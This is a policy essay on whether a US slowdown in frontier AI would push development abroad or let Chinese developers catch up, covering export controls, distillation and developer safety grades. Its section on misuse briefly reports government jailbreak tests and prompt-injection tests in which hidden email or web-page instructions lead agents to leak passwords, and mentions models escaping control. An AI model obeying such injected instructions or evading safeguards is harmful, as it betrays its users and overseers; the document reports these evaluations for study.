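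A developer that moved might not have to wait for new chips either. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably goes to users other than the leading frontier companies. With enough money, the developer could outbid some of these users for chips already abroad.

### Money, models and staff

Investors can move money abroad in a day if no government stops them. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times China's $12.4 billion (Fortune, 2026). A developer could move its laboratory abroad and keep its American investors, but if it lost them, replacing them would be hard.

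Companies can also change their legal seat quickly. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* describes how Tesla and SpaceX moved theirs from Delaware to Texas after Delaware made it easier to leave. Such a move changes which courts settle a company's disputes, but it doesn't relocate the company's engineers and data centers, which a law against large training runs would normally cover.

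Model weights are easy to copy abroad, but the knowledge needed to train the next model is harder to send, since much of it is in the heads of the people who trained the last one.

Top Chinese AI researchers in the United States have mostly stayed there, despite visa delays, suspicion of espionage and better opportunities in China. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked 100 leading researchers who had studied in China as undergraduates and worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had left for Chinese ones and three were in other countries.

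A few departures can still matter a great deal. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, in 2023. He left when there was no American slowdown, but his company shows that one researcher with foreign training and local funding can start a developer that approaches the frontier.

Stanford HAI also found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year alone, though more still arrive than leave. If a slowdown began now, people could easily blame it for a decline that had already started.

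AI may make companies more mobile. Inference Magazine argues that as AI agents do more of a company's work, more of its labour can move between data centers. A developer whose models did most of its research would lose less by leaving human staff behind, but it would depend even more on chips.

### Why American companies might be unable to leave

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an article by the American AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the president could easily stop a frontier developer from leaving and probably would. The article is about a company that wants to escape the American government's power altogether, which would require moving its chips, staff, money and models abroad and no longer relying on American cloud providers.

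The president could stop a company from moving its AI chips abroad by using the Export Administration Regulations, the rules on which goods may leave the country. Advanced AI chips already fall under these rules, and the president can change what the rules cover. Taking a controlled chip abroad counts as an export even if the company keeps it.

Money and models could fall under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president who declares an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. A company moving abroad would almost certainly need such transactions, for example to rent an office. Neither power requires a new vote in Congress, and violators can go to prison. Redwood Research acknowledges a recent ruling against President Trump's tariffs but considers it a different matter, because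 tariffs are taxes and these measures would be outright restrictions.

A frontier AI company could not plausibly move abroad in secret. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know, and the company would have to move millions of chips, while smugglers usually move a few thousand at a time. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, though the true figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. But many separate smugglers moved those chips over several years, whereas a frontier company would have to move chips whose location the government already knows.

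The company could instead abandon its American assets and start again abroad, but Redwood Research thinks it would lose its place at the frontier. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centers in the United States. Chip manufacturers elsewhere use American equipment and software, so the US government could press them not to supply the company. Every major international bank does business in the United States and would be reluctant to defy the government, so even paying salaries would be difficult.

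A president could stop a company from leaving, but the prediction that one would do so is based on politics. The White House called AI dominance a "national security imperative" in 2025, and both parties in Congress have supported limits on chip sales. Redwood Research expects the government to block even a move to an ally, because the United States has already pressed allies to enforce its chip controls and its sanctions on Iran. Redwood concludes that companies that want to prevent regulation cannot credibly threaten to leave.

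The government has since shown how quickly it can restrict a model. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. The case did not involve a relocation, but it makes it more plausible that the government would treat moving a model abroad as an export.

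The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. In 2022, 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American organisations had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. A long ban on working with the best models would give researchers without American citizenship a strong reason to leave the country.

### A president who lets them go

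A president can also decide not to use these powers. Congress or a state such as California might impose a slowdown that the president opposes, as Trump does. His administration, disliking the restriction at home, could then allow a company to build its next data centers in the Gulf. A president who supports the slowdown is much more likely to use the powers, since letting the same work continue abroad would defeat its purpose.

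The Trump administration has been fairly willing to allow AI chip exports. Redwood Research argues that letting a frontier developer leave is different, because selling chips abroad earns money for American companies and makes other countries rely on American technology, while losing a developer would do neither. The government can also stop chip exports later, but it would struggle to bring a company back.

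Gradual expansion abroad is harder to stop than a sudden departure. A company that opens one data center in Abu Dhabi and another in Norway remains American, and no single step looks like an attempt to leave. A Biden administration rule would have required companies to keep at least half their compute in the United States, but the government has since rescinded it. Redwood Research expects even a gradual departure to provoke a backlash. However, if a law limited training only in American data centers, a company could avoid the limit by training abroad while keeping its American headquarters, banks and investors.

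Founding a new company abroad is another way around the controls. Redwood Research accepts that people could leave with their own money, but doubts that they would remember enough to compete with American developers. During a slowdown, though, those developers would have paused or slowed down, so they would be easier to catch up with. Some founders might already live abroad. Researchers who had worked in Paris for Google DeepMind and Meta founded the French developer Mistral in 2023 without needing American permission. A company like this would still need chips, which the United States could refuse to supply.

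### Smaller countries

No other democracy has as much power over developers as the United States. Britain could forbid a company to export a model but could not cut the company off from American chips or banks. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. If Britain restricted frontier research, Google could give the work to its teams in California without moving anyone.

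A small country may also have only one or two developers to lose. Of the 164 frontier models in one sample from 2025, Chinese organisations released 79, American organisations 68, and the rest of the world 17, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the industry's supply chain. If a small country's only frontier developer moved and continued as before, the leakage rate would be 100 percent. But the developer would most likely move to the United States, which has the chips and the investors, and safety rules there might be no weaker than those it left.

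### Threats to leave and products held back

Companies have threatened to leave more often than they have left. In May 2023 Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the European Union's planned AI law, but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave, and in September it announced an office in Dublin.

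Even if Altman had carried out his threat, OpenAI would have withdrawn only its products from Europe. It trained its models in the United States, so Europeans would have lost ChatGPT while frontier development continued elsewhere. The loss of European revenue could have slowed OpenAI's research slightly.

Some products reached Europe late. Google expanded its Bard chatbot to most of the world in May 2023 but didn't release it in the EU until July, after discussions with privacy regulators. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release in the EU its next models that could process images, because the rules were too unpredictable. Yet Meta kept its AI research laboratory in Paris. These delays show that companies will give up European customers for a time to avoid legal risk, but they are not evidence that the rules drove any research abroad.

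SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes. OpenAI warned in August 2024 that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it would apply to any company doing business in the state, wherever the company had its headquarters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so neither claim was tested.

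California passed the milder SB 53 a year later, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco. This is a weak test of whether regulation drives developers away, because complying with the law costs them little. Even a move from California to Texas wouldn't be leakage from a national slowdown, because a federal law would cover both states.

In early 2026, Anthropic had a much stronger reason to leave. It had refused to let the American military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. According to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026), Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic.

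Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, wrote to Anthropic inviting it to move to the city, according to City AM's *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move to London*. PYMNTS, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that British government officials prepared proposals for a larger London office and a second stock market listing there. Anthropic already had about 200 employees in Britain, according to AI News, and in April it expanded in London while remaining in the United States.

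Hegseth's measure against Anthropic is the closest thing to a real test of whether a frontier developer would leave a country with a hostile government. But Anthropic could still train any model it liked and defend itself in court, where it won an order blocking the measure while the case continued. A company facing a lawful ban on its main activity would have more to gain by leaving.

### Visa limits and research jobs

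Statements by companies and politicians are poor evidence of what causes a move. Better evidence comes from American limits on H-1B visas, which allow companies to employ graduates in specialised jobs for up to six years. These limits have made it harder for companies to hire skilled foreigners at home. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2020) examines whether American multinationals responded by hiring more people abroad.

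Glennon, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, compared the number of workers each company asked for with the number of visas it received, and linked this to government data on its foreign offices. She used two methods to separate the effect of the visa limits from other reasons to expand abroad. One used the government's 2004 cut in the number of visas, which affected some companies far more than others. Companies that depended on the visas increased their foreign employment by 27 percent more than less dependent companies did.

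The other method used the lotteries that the government held in years with too many visa applications. Because winners were drawn at random, two similar companies could receive different numbers of visas. If those that received fewer then hired more people abroad, the shortage of visas was very probably the cause. Both methods showed that companies expanded their existing foreign offices and opened new ones, mainly in Canada, India and China. Research-intensive jobs were the most affected.

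For every refused visa, the average multinational hired 0.4 people abroad, and the most international companies hired 0.9. If each refusal meant one fewer job at home, the leakage rates would be 40 and 90 percent. The difference suggests that companies can shift work much more easily if they already have offices in other countries, as the large AI developers do.

These percentages apply to jobs, but frontier training also needs chips. A researcher can work from almost any office, so the study is better evidence about the search for new algorithms than about large training runs. The visa limits also left the work legal everywhere, whereas a slowdown law could forbid an American company to do the restricted research even in its foreign offices. Hiring people abroad would then not help the company continue that research.

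### Carbon prices and data centers

The study by Umweltbundesamt examines whether carbon prices drive AI data centers out of places such as the European Union. It finds that much AI computing could move in principle, because companies can send the work to another data center over the internet. But it forecasts only moderate leakage, mainly because the industry is growing quickly and can pass the extra cost on to customers. Data protection rules and companies' own climate goals also discourage moves.

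Those conclusions come largely from economic theory, since the study did not observe companies before and after a carbon price took effect. AI compute is already concentrated in the United States and China, which have weaker climate policies than the EU, but carbon prices may not be the reason, because companies also care about chips, investors and the total price of electricity.

These findings, like those from Europe's carbon market, provide little evidence about a pause, because a developer cannot pass a ban on to its customers. Data protection rules would also do little to keep training in the country if the training data contained no protected information.

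The study predicts more leakage if foreign data centers have spare capacity, and that prediction does apply to a pause. While customers are competing for every available chip, a restricted developer would have to outbid them or wait for new data centers. If the AI boom ended and left data centers half empty in countries without a pause, the developer could rent one and start training within weeks.

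## What happens to Chinese AI when American AI slows

If a slowdown covered every American developer, most of the capable developers outside it would be Chinese. How fast they kept advancing would depend on how much of their progress comes from their own chips and research, and how much comes from learning from American models.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model and compares when American and Chinese models reached the same score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.05 in November 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini had scored almost the same in April, nearly seven months earlier.

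Measurements from 2026 mostly fall within that range but differ on the trend. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and claimed that the gap was widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites an independent index on which the gap has stayed about the same. Britain's AI Security Institute thinks the gap is shrinking. It found that the best Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Late in 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* put the gap at six and a half months.

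Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimates that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind closed ones. It also calculates that the length of task open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. At those rates, open models would overtake closed ones in roughly a year. But developers who improve by copying cannot sustain the faster rate once they catch up with the models they copy.

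Gaps in test scores are harder to interpret than gaps measured in months, because they shrink as models approach the maximum score. According to Inc. Russia, Bloomberg Intelligence found the best Chinese models about 3 percent behind in autumn 2026, down from 9 percent in May.

American companies often keep their best models private for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to Epoch AI's average, which would put the true American lead at about nine months.

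These figures all measure how long ago an American model could first do what a Chinese model can do now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes this from the time a Chinese developer will need to reach today's American level, which can be much longer. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to reach the leader's current level. Anyone planning a slowdown needs the second figure, which is more uncertain because it is a forecast.

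### What Chinese developers learn from American ones

ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Besides copying methods, the developers can often buy specialised training data for much less than an American company paid a few months earlier.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's solutions, has attracted the most attention. American companies now spend more than half their computing power on techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and learns from its successes, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Distillation can let a developer skip much of this trial and error. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose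 from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the American think tank CNAS, describes other ways to use a stronger model. A developer can ask it to invent practice tasks, remove errors from training data or grade the weaker model's attempts.

Chinese companies have collected answers from American models on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting answers from Claude in more than 16 million exchanges. CNAS cites an estimate that these contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. By comparison, DeepSeek used about 6.4 billion tokens to train R1 to imitate good solutions. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than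 180 million messages in five months.

It is hard to tell how much distilling American models has improved Chinese ones. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the American researcher Nathan Lambert calls the impact of the campaigns that Anthropic described in February "very mixed". CNAS explains that measuring the effect directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the data from American models and once without. No outsider has the model and data to do this, and such training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores don't settle the question either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in subjects like coding, which may be easy to distil but is also commercially valuable, so Chinese companies might have concentrated on it anyway.

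In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who leads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, said that distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese developers keep up. She stressed that Chinese researchers are innovative. She also described other ways for know-how to escape. In 2023, for example, an intruder took information about OpenAI's methods from the company's internal messages. If American companies slowed down, original research in China would continue, but the American industry would have fewer new secrets to lose.

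### What a sixteenfold advantage is worth

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, has estimated how many months distillation gains for China. ChinaTalk describes the calculation:

1. The top American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, this advantage alone should give the United States a lead of about 13 months.
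3. Distillation recovers about half of that, or 6.5 months.

The sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, each worth about 3.25 months. A gain of 6.5 months therefore equals two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

The second and third steps are both uncertain. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. By that conversion, a sixteenfold advantage would give the United States a lead of 14 to 29 months. The measured lead is only seven months, and if distillation accounts for 6.5 months, it could explain as little as a third of the difference.

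IFP based the third step on the few available experiments, including DeepSeek's. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho looked at similar evidence and found that the benefit of distillation depended heavily on the test. Distilling R1 into smaller models saved several times the initial training compute on difficult science questions, but more than a hundred times on a mathematics test. Across a broad range of tasks, he guessed that distillation could make a developer's compute go several times further, which is consistent with IFP's fourfold figure. He warned that distilled models may do well on particular tests and worse elsewhere.

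Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, also estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times. But Khan co-wrote a recent IFP report on AI policy, so his estimate may not be independent.

Some people see the steadiness of the gap as evidence of copying. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that if Chinese developers were innovating independently, they would not always be a few months behind. Ho thinks the gap has held steady because the compute gap has changed little, and two countries whose compute grows at the same rate would stay about the same distance apart even if neither copied the other.

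ChinaTalk suspects that fast following as a whole shortens China's lag by slightly more than 6.5 months, because it includes cheaper data, theft and borrowed ideas as well as distillation. It estimates that without these advantages China would be 13 to 14 months behind the United States.

### A year at half pace

Suppose the United States starts seven months ahead and develops AI at half its usual pace for 12 months. American developers make six months of progress, measured at their old pace. Let *s* be the share of China's pace that depends on the American pace. Chinese developers lose half of that share, so they make 12 − 6*s* months of progress. At the end of the year, the American lead in months is:

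*7 + 6 − (12 − 6s) = 1 + 6s*

| Share of China's pace that depends on the US (*s*) | Chinese progress in the year | American lead at the end | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 1 month | 0% |
| 0.5 | 9 months | 4 months | −50% |
| 1 | 6 months | 7 months | −100% |

In the leakage rates, a month of progress counts as the same amount of development in both countries. Whenever *s* is above zero, Chinese developers make less progress than they would have without the American slowdown, so leakage is negative. The American lead still shrinks unless *s* is 1.

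IFP estimated how many months distillation has gained for Chinese developers. Converting that estimate to *s*, the share of their speed that depends on the United States, requires an assumption about how that gain changes as the gap narrows. Suppose that China would be 14 months behind on compute alone, and that distillation always halves the gap. A year of American development at half pace would cut the 14 months to eight, and distillation would halve that to four, the same result as an *s* of 0.5. But if distillation gained seven months however close China came, the gap would fall to one month, as it does when *s* is zero.

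Recovering a share of the gap is more plausible, because developers can learn less from a model that is only slightly better than their own. But Chinese developers may still have more to learn from existing American models. If so, they could keep up their speed for a while after the Americans slowed down, and *s* would be lower in a short slowdown than in a long one.

With an *s* of 0.5, a seven-month lead would last 28 months at half pace, twice as long as if *s* were zero. Two years at half pace would delay American AI by one year, the shorter of the delays Amodei hopes for, and the United States would still be about a month ahead. A two-year delay would take four years at half pace, and China would catch up long before then.

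The example leaves out displacement and any response by the Chinese government, both of which could speed up Chinese development. If *s* is 0.5, they would have to add more than three months of progress during the year for leakage to become positive.

### Limits on inputs and delayed releases

ChinaTalk considers two ways to slow American AI. One is to limit what companies use to develop it, for example by capping their compute or restricting how far they automate research. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, because each further improvement in AI requires several times more compute. A company that gives up half its compute therefore loses much less than half its lead.

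IFP's figures allow a rough estimate of the loss. If the top American companies gave up half their compute, their advantage in compute would fall from sixteenfold to eightfold, and the lead from compute alone would shrink from 13 months to slightly less than ten. If distillation still erased half of that lead, the actual lead would fall from 6.5 months to about five.

The longer a fixed cap lasted, the more it would erode American companies' lead in compute. If their compute stayed the same while Chinese companies' grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's has, a sixteenfold advantage would disappear in a little over two years. China's shortage of chips makes such rapid growth unlikely, but a cap might still need to rise over time to preserve the lead.

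Restricting automated research could have a different effect. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose giving companies incentives to move resources from this research to safety work, new applications and serving customers once it passes a danger threshold. Under such a policy, AI might still improve much faster than it does today, so Chinese developers would have plenty of new models to copy. But the United States might give up a growing advantage. Epoch AI expects companies with more compute to be able to run more AI systems as researchers, and says this could widen the gap even if the compute ratio stays the same.

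In ChinaTalk's other scenario, companies can keep building new models but must wait longer before releasing them, to allow for safety testing. Chinese developers could not distil the new models until they were released, so ChinaTalk thinks the true American lead would probably hold and might even grow.

Suppose an American company finishes a model in January. If it releases the model immediately, a Chinese developer matches it in August, seven months later. If the company waits until July and the Chinese developer can do nothing useful in the meantime, the developer matches the model the following February. The gap between releases is still seven months, but the true lead, counted from January, has grown to 13. If the wait delays the Chinese developer by only three months, the developer matches the model in November. The gap between releases is then four months, so China appears to be catching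 up, although the true lead has grown from seven months to ten.

Delayed releases can cause negative leakage with little slowdown at home, but they do little about the risk of a model escaping control inside the company that built it. ChinaTalk does not call delayed releases pacing, because capabilities would keep growing at the same speed. American companies would lose revenue under either delayed releases or pacing, but ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese companies.

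### Chinese chips and research

Chinese developers would slow down less if they could replace American technology with their own. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. American chips will provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. China also lacks the fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16 percent of its AI chips in 2026.

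In an earlier forecast, the AI Futures Project did not expect China to make significant numbers of its own AI chips until the early 2030s, or the late 2030s if the United States enforced tighter export controls. A slowdown that began now and lasted a year or two would therefore probably end before Chinese factories could make up the difference, but one that lasted into the 2030s might give them enough time to do so.

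Chinese companies can get some chips more quickly by renting them abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. If a cap on American training freed more chips in these countries, Chinese developers could rent them too.

Original Chinese research is a better reason to think *s* is well below 1. DeepSeek has invented techniques that make models more efficient, and the Hindustan Times reports that more than half the world's leading AI researchers are of Chinese origin, though many of them work in the United States. If a Chinese company made a breakthrough as important as reasoning models, it could overtake a slower American industry.

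However, Ho sees little reason to expect developers with less compute to innovate faster, because they need compute to test their ideas. He notes that OpenAI and Google, which both have plenty of compute, developed modern language models and reasoning models.

Some Chinese research also builds on products that Americans launched first. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that new American models or features usually have Chinese equivalents within four to six months. It cites a source who said DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. If the American industry slowed, Chinese companies would have fewer such examples to follow, though they now need little convincing that large AI models are worth building.

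Open-weight models could keep Chinese progress going for a while. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has learned from an American model, others can learn from that developer's model. Weaker Chinese companies could therefore keep catching up with the strongest one during an American slowdown. This would leave more developers close to the frontier, but it would not help the strongest company move beyond it.

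### If distillation stops

American companies are already making distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers are collecting 90 to 99 percent less data. In OpenAI's tests, the success rate of people trying to recover hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent.

Nobody knows how long this will last. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through computers in other countries, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. ChinaTalk says that hiding the reasoning protects coding ability less well, because customers still see the finished code and many of the steps the model took. A distiller can check that the code works, then train on it. Coding ability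 matters particularly because AI that codes well can help build its successor or attack other computer systems.

Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that China's technology giants need distillation much less than independent developers do, because they have data from their other businesses. It noted that Anthropic had not accused any of the giants of distillation, but Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of distilling Claude through 151 million exchanges in three months.

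In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, banned the company's AI division from continuing to distill other companies' models. The Chinese outlet LatePost reported that he thought distillation could close the gap with the leaders but would make it hard to overtake them. Another report said he wanted to avoid angering the White House. Zhang admitted that ByteDance was falling behind as a result of the ban. His admission supports the idea that distillation matters, although he might also have been explaining away other problems.

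If other Chinese developers followed ByteDance, or American defences worked, an American slowdown would do less to slow China. Hindustan Times suggests that American companies might regret cutting off developers who would otherwise have stayed dependent on them. But the United States would also start with a larger lead. Suppose that, without fast following, the lead grew to 14 months and *s* fell to zero. After a year at half pace, the United States would still be eight months ahead, compared with four months in the earlier example. Ending distillation would therefore protect the lead, even though leakage would be zero instead of negative. The lead would take time to grow, however, so a slowdown that began immediately would start from about seven months.

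### Money, researchers and the Chinese government

A slowdown could also send customers, investors and researchers to China. Its six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, so if those two lost 5 percent of their revenue to the Chinese six, the six companies' revenue would rise by half. They would still need chips to use the money for frontier training, and chips are harder for Chinese companies to obtain.

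Qian doubts that enough researchers would move to affect frontier progress during a slowdown. Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and their shortage of compute leaves researchers less free to try new ideas. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic. However, Qian is describing American companies working at full speed. Researchers value those companies partly for their compute and the chance to see the newest advances. A strict cap would reduce both, but a delay before release would not.

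The Chinese government could have a larger effect than customers or researchers. Chinese commentators have so far treated American talk of slowing down with suspicion. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told the state newspaper Global Times that "no company will actually slow down" (*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). If officials agree with him, an American announcement will not persuade them to relax, but a slowdown they could verify might.

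China could also combine the chips now divided among its many companies. The leading American companies have sixteen times as much AI compute as their Chinese counterparts, but the United States as a whole has only about five times as much as China. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, China gathers 10 percent of the world's AI compute into one national project, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent. That company would then have only one and a half to two times as much compute as the Chinese project, a lead of just two to three months by IFP's conversion, even before accounting for distillation.

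The scenario assumes that China could quickly move nearly all its chips into the project, including those that companies use to serve customers. China starts doing this in 2026, while the United States is still racing, so the project would be part of the baseline. If the government instead created such a project only because it saw an opening during an American slowdown, the additional development would be leakage, and it could easily outweigh what Chinese developers lost by having less to copy.

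## Whether development abroad would be more dangerous

If an American slowdown pushed frontier work abroad, the harm would depend on how careful developers there were. People who warn about leakage usually assume that Chinese developers take more risks than American ones. Chinese companies publish less about safety, and government tests found their models easier to misuse. But the most serious known accidents of 2026 happened at American companies.

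### Grades for nine companies

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. The institute, a nonprofit, organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Overall scores can range from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Home country | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Current harms |
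|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | B− | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US (based in UK) | 2.01 | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | C− | D+ | D− |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D− | F | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D− | F | C− |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The five American companies' grades average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies' average 0.74. But xAI scores lower than Z.ai and Alibaba, so the effect of a slowdown would depend on which company lost work and which gained it. By these grades, customers who left Anthropic for DeepSeek would be moving to a much less careful developer, unlike those who left xAI for Alibaba.

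The Chinese companies do worst on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities, because they disclose almost nothing for the experts to grade. They do better on current harms, which covers test results and known incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba score higher than Meta and xAI in that category.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor disclosure from poor practice. A company that tests its models thoroughly but publishes nothing may get the same grade as one that never tests them. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's questionnaire.

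### Promises and tests

A safety framework describes which dangerous capabilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with one. All five American companies in the table have published a framework, but none of the three Chinese companies has. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, many developers promised to write one. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that compliance was patchy worldwide and that no Chinese signatory had kept the promise. DeepSeek was also absent when Chinese developers renewed a separate set of commitments in 2025.

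Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory, has done more, publishing a framework and the results of its own tests for extreme risks. Chinese researchers therefore know how to run such tests, and companies could adopt their methods if they wanted to.

American companies' safety frameworks are often weak. According to the Future of Life Institute, they rarely set numerical thresholds for the test results that would trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's safety advisers, and xAI has no procedure linking bad test results to release decisions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous.

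The leading American companies publish detailed tests of whether their models could help with cyberattacks, weapons or AI research, but almost none lets independent experts review this work properly. OpenAI told the institute that its own staff had been using the model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it. Tests that finish this late can protect the public from a dangerous release, but they come too late to stop a model from causing harm inside the company or escaping from it.

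### Resistance to misuse

Outside testers can measure how well a model resists misuse without relying on what its developer discloses. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of clearly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8 percent (NIST, 2025).

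CAISI also tested AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page that an agent reads, for example telling it to send the attacker a password. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents using American models.

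These tests may not reflect what users of DeepSeek's own app experience. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the models from their weights instead of through the developer's service, so the tests left out any extra filters in that service. But anyone can download the weights and run them without filters, so the result is a fair measure of what a criminal could do.

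In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. However, Kimi K3 was less capable than the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for those models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

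The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measured only ability. A criminal using the public version of an American model would have to get past its safeguards, so Kimi K3 may be more useful to them despite being weaker. The American models would be more dangerous if someone stole them or if they acted without instructions.

CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, but evidence from China is similar. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, tracks the risks of models from both countries. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk over a year, while the risk from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models spiked and then fell.

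The evidence has kept changing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but protection against loss of control was not. By August its measures of risk had risen severalfold. In October it reported that Kimi had restricted its help with cyberattacks, so the July test may already overstate how careless Moonshot is.

### Open weights and stolen weights

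Chinese companies release the weights of their best models much more often than American companies do. UK AISI points out that once a developer releases a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor users, fix weak safeguards or withdraw the model.

The most capable models are now American and closed. If Chinese developers took the lead during an American slowdown and kept releasing their models' weights, anyone could download the world's most capable model. This could be more dangerous than one would expect from the change in total development alone.

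Beijing might not allow Chinese companies to release their best models openly. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging policy under which companies could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China. CNAS (2026) cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their best models. By late October, China had new export controls on AI, although Concordia AI did not expect them to end open releases.

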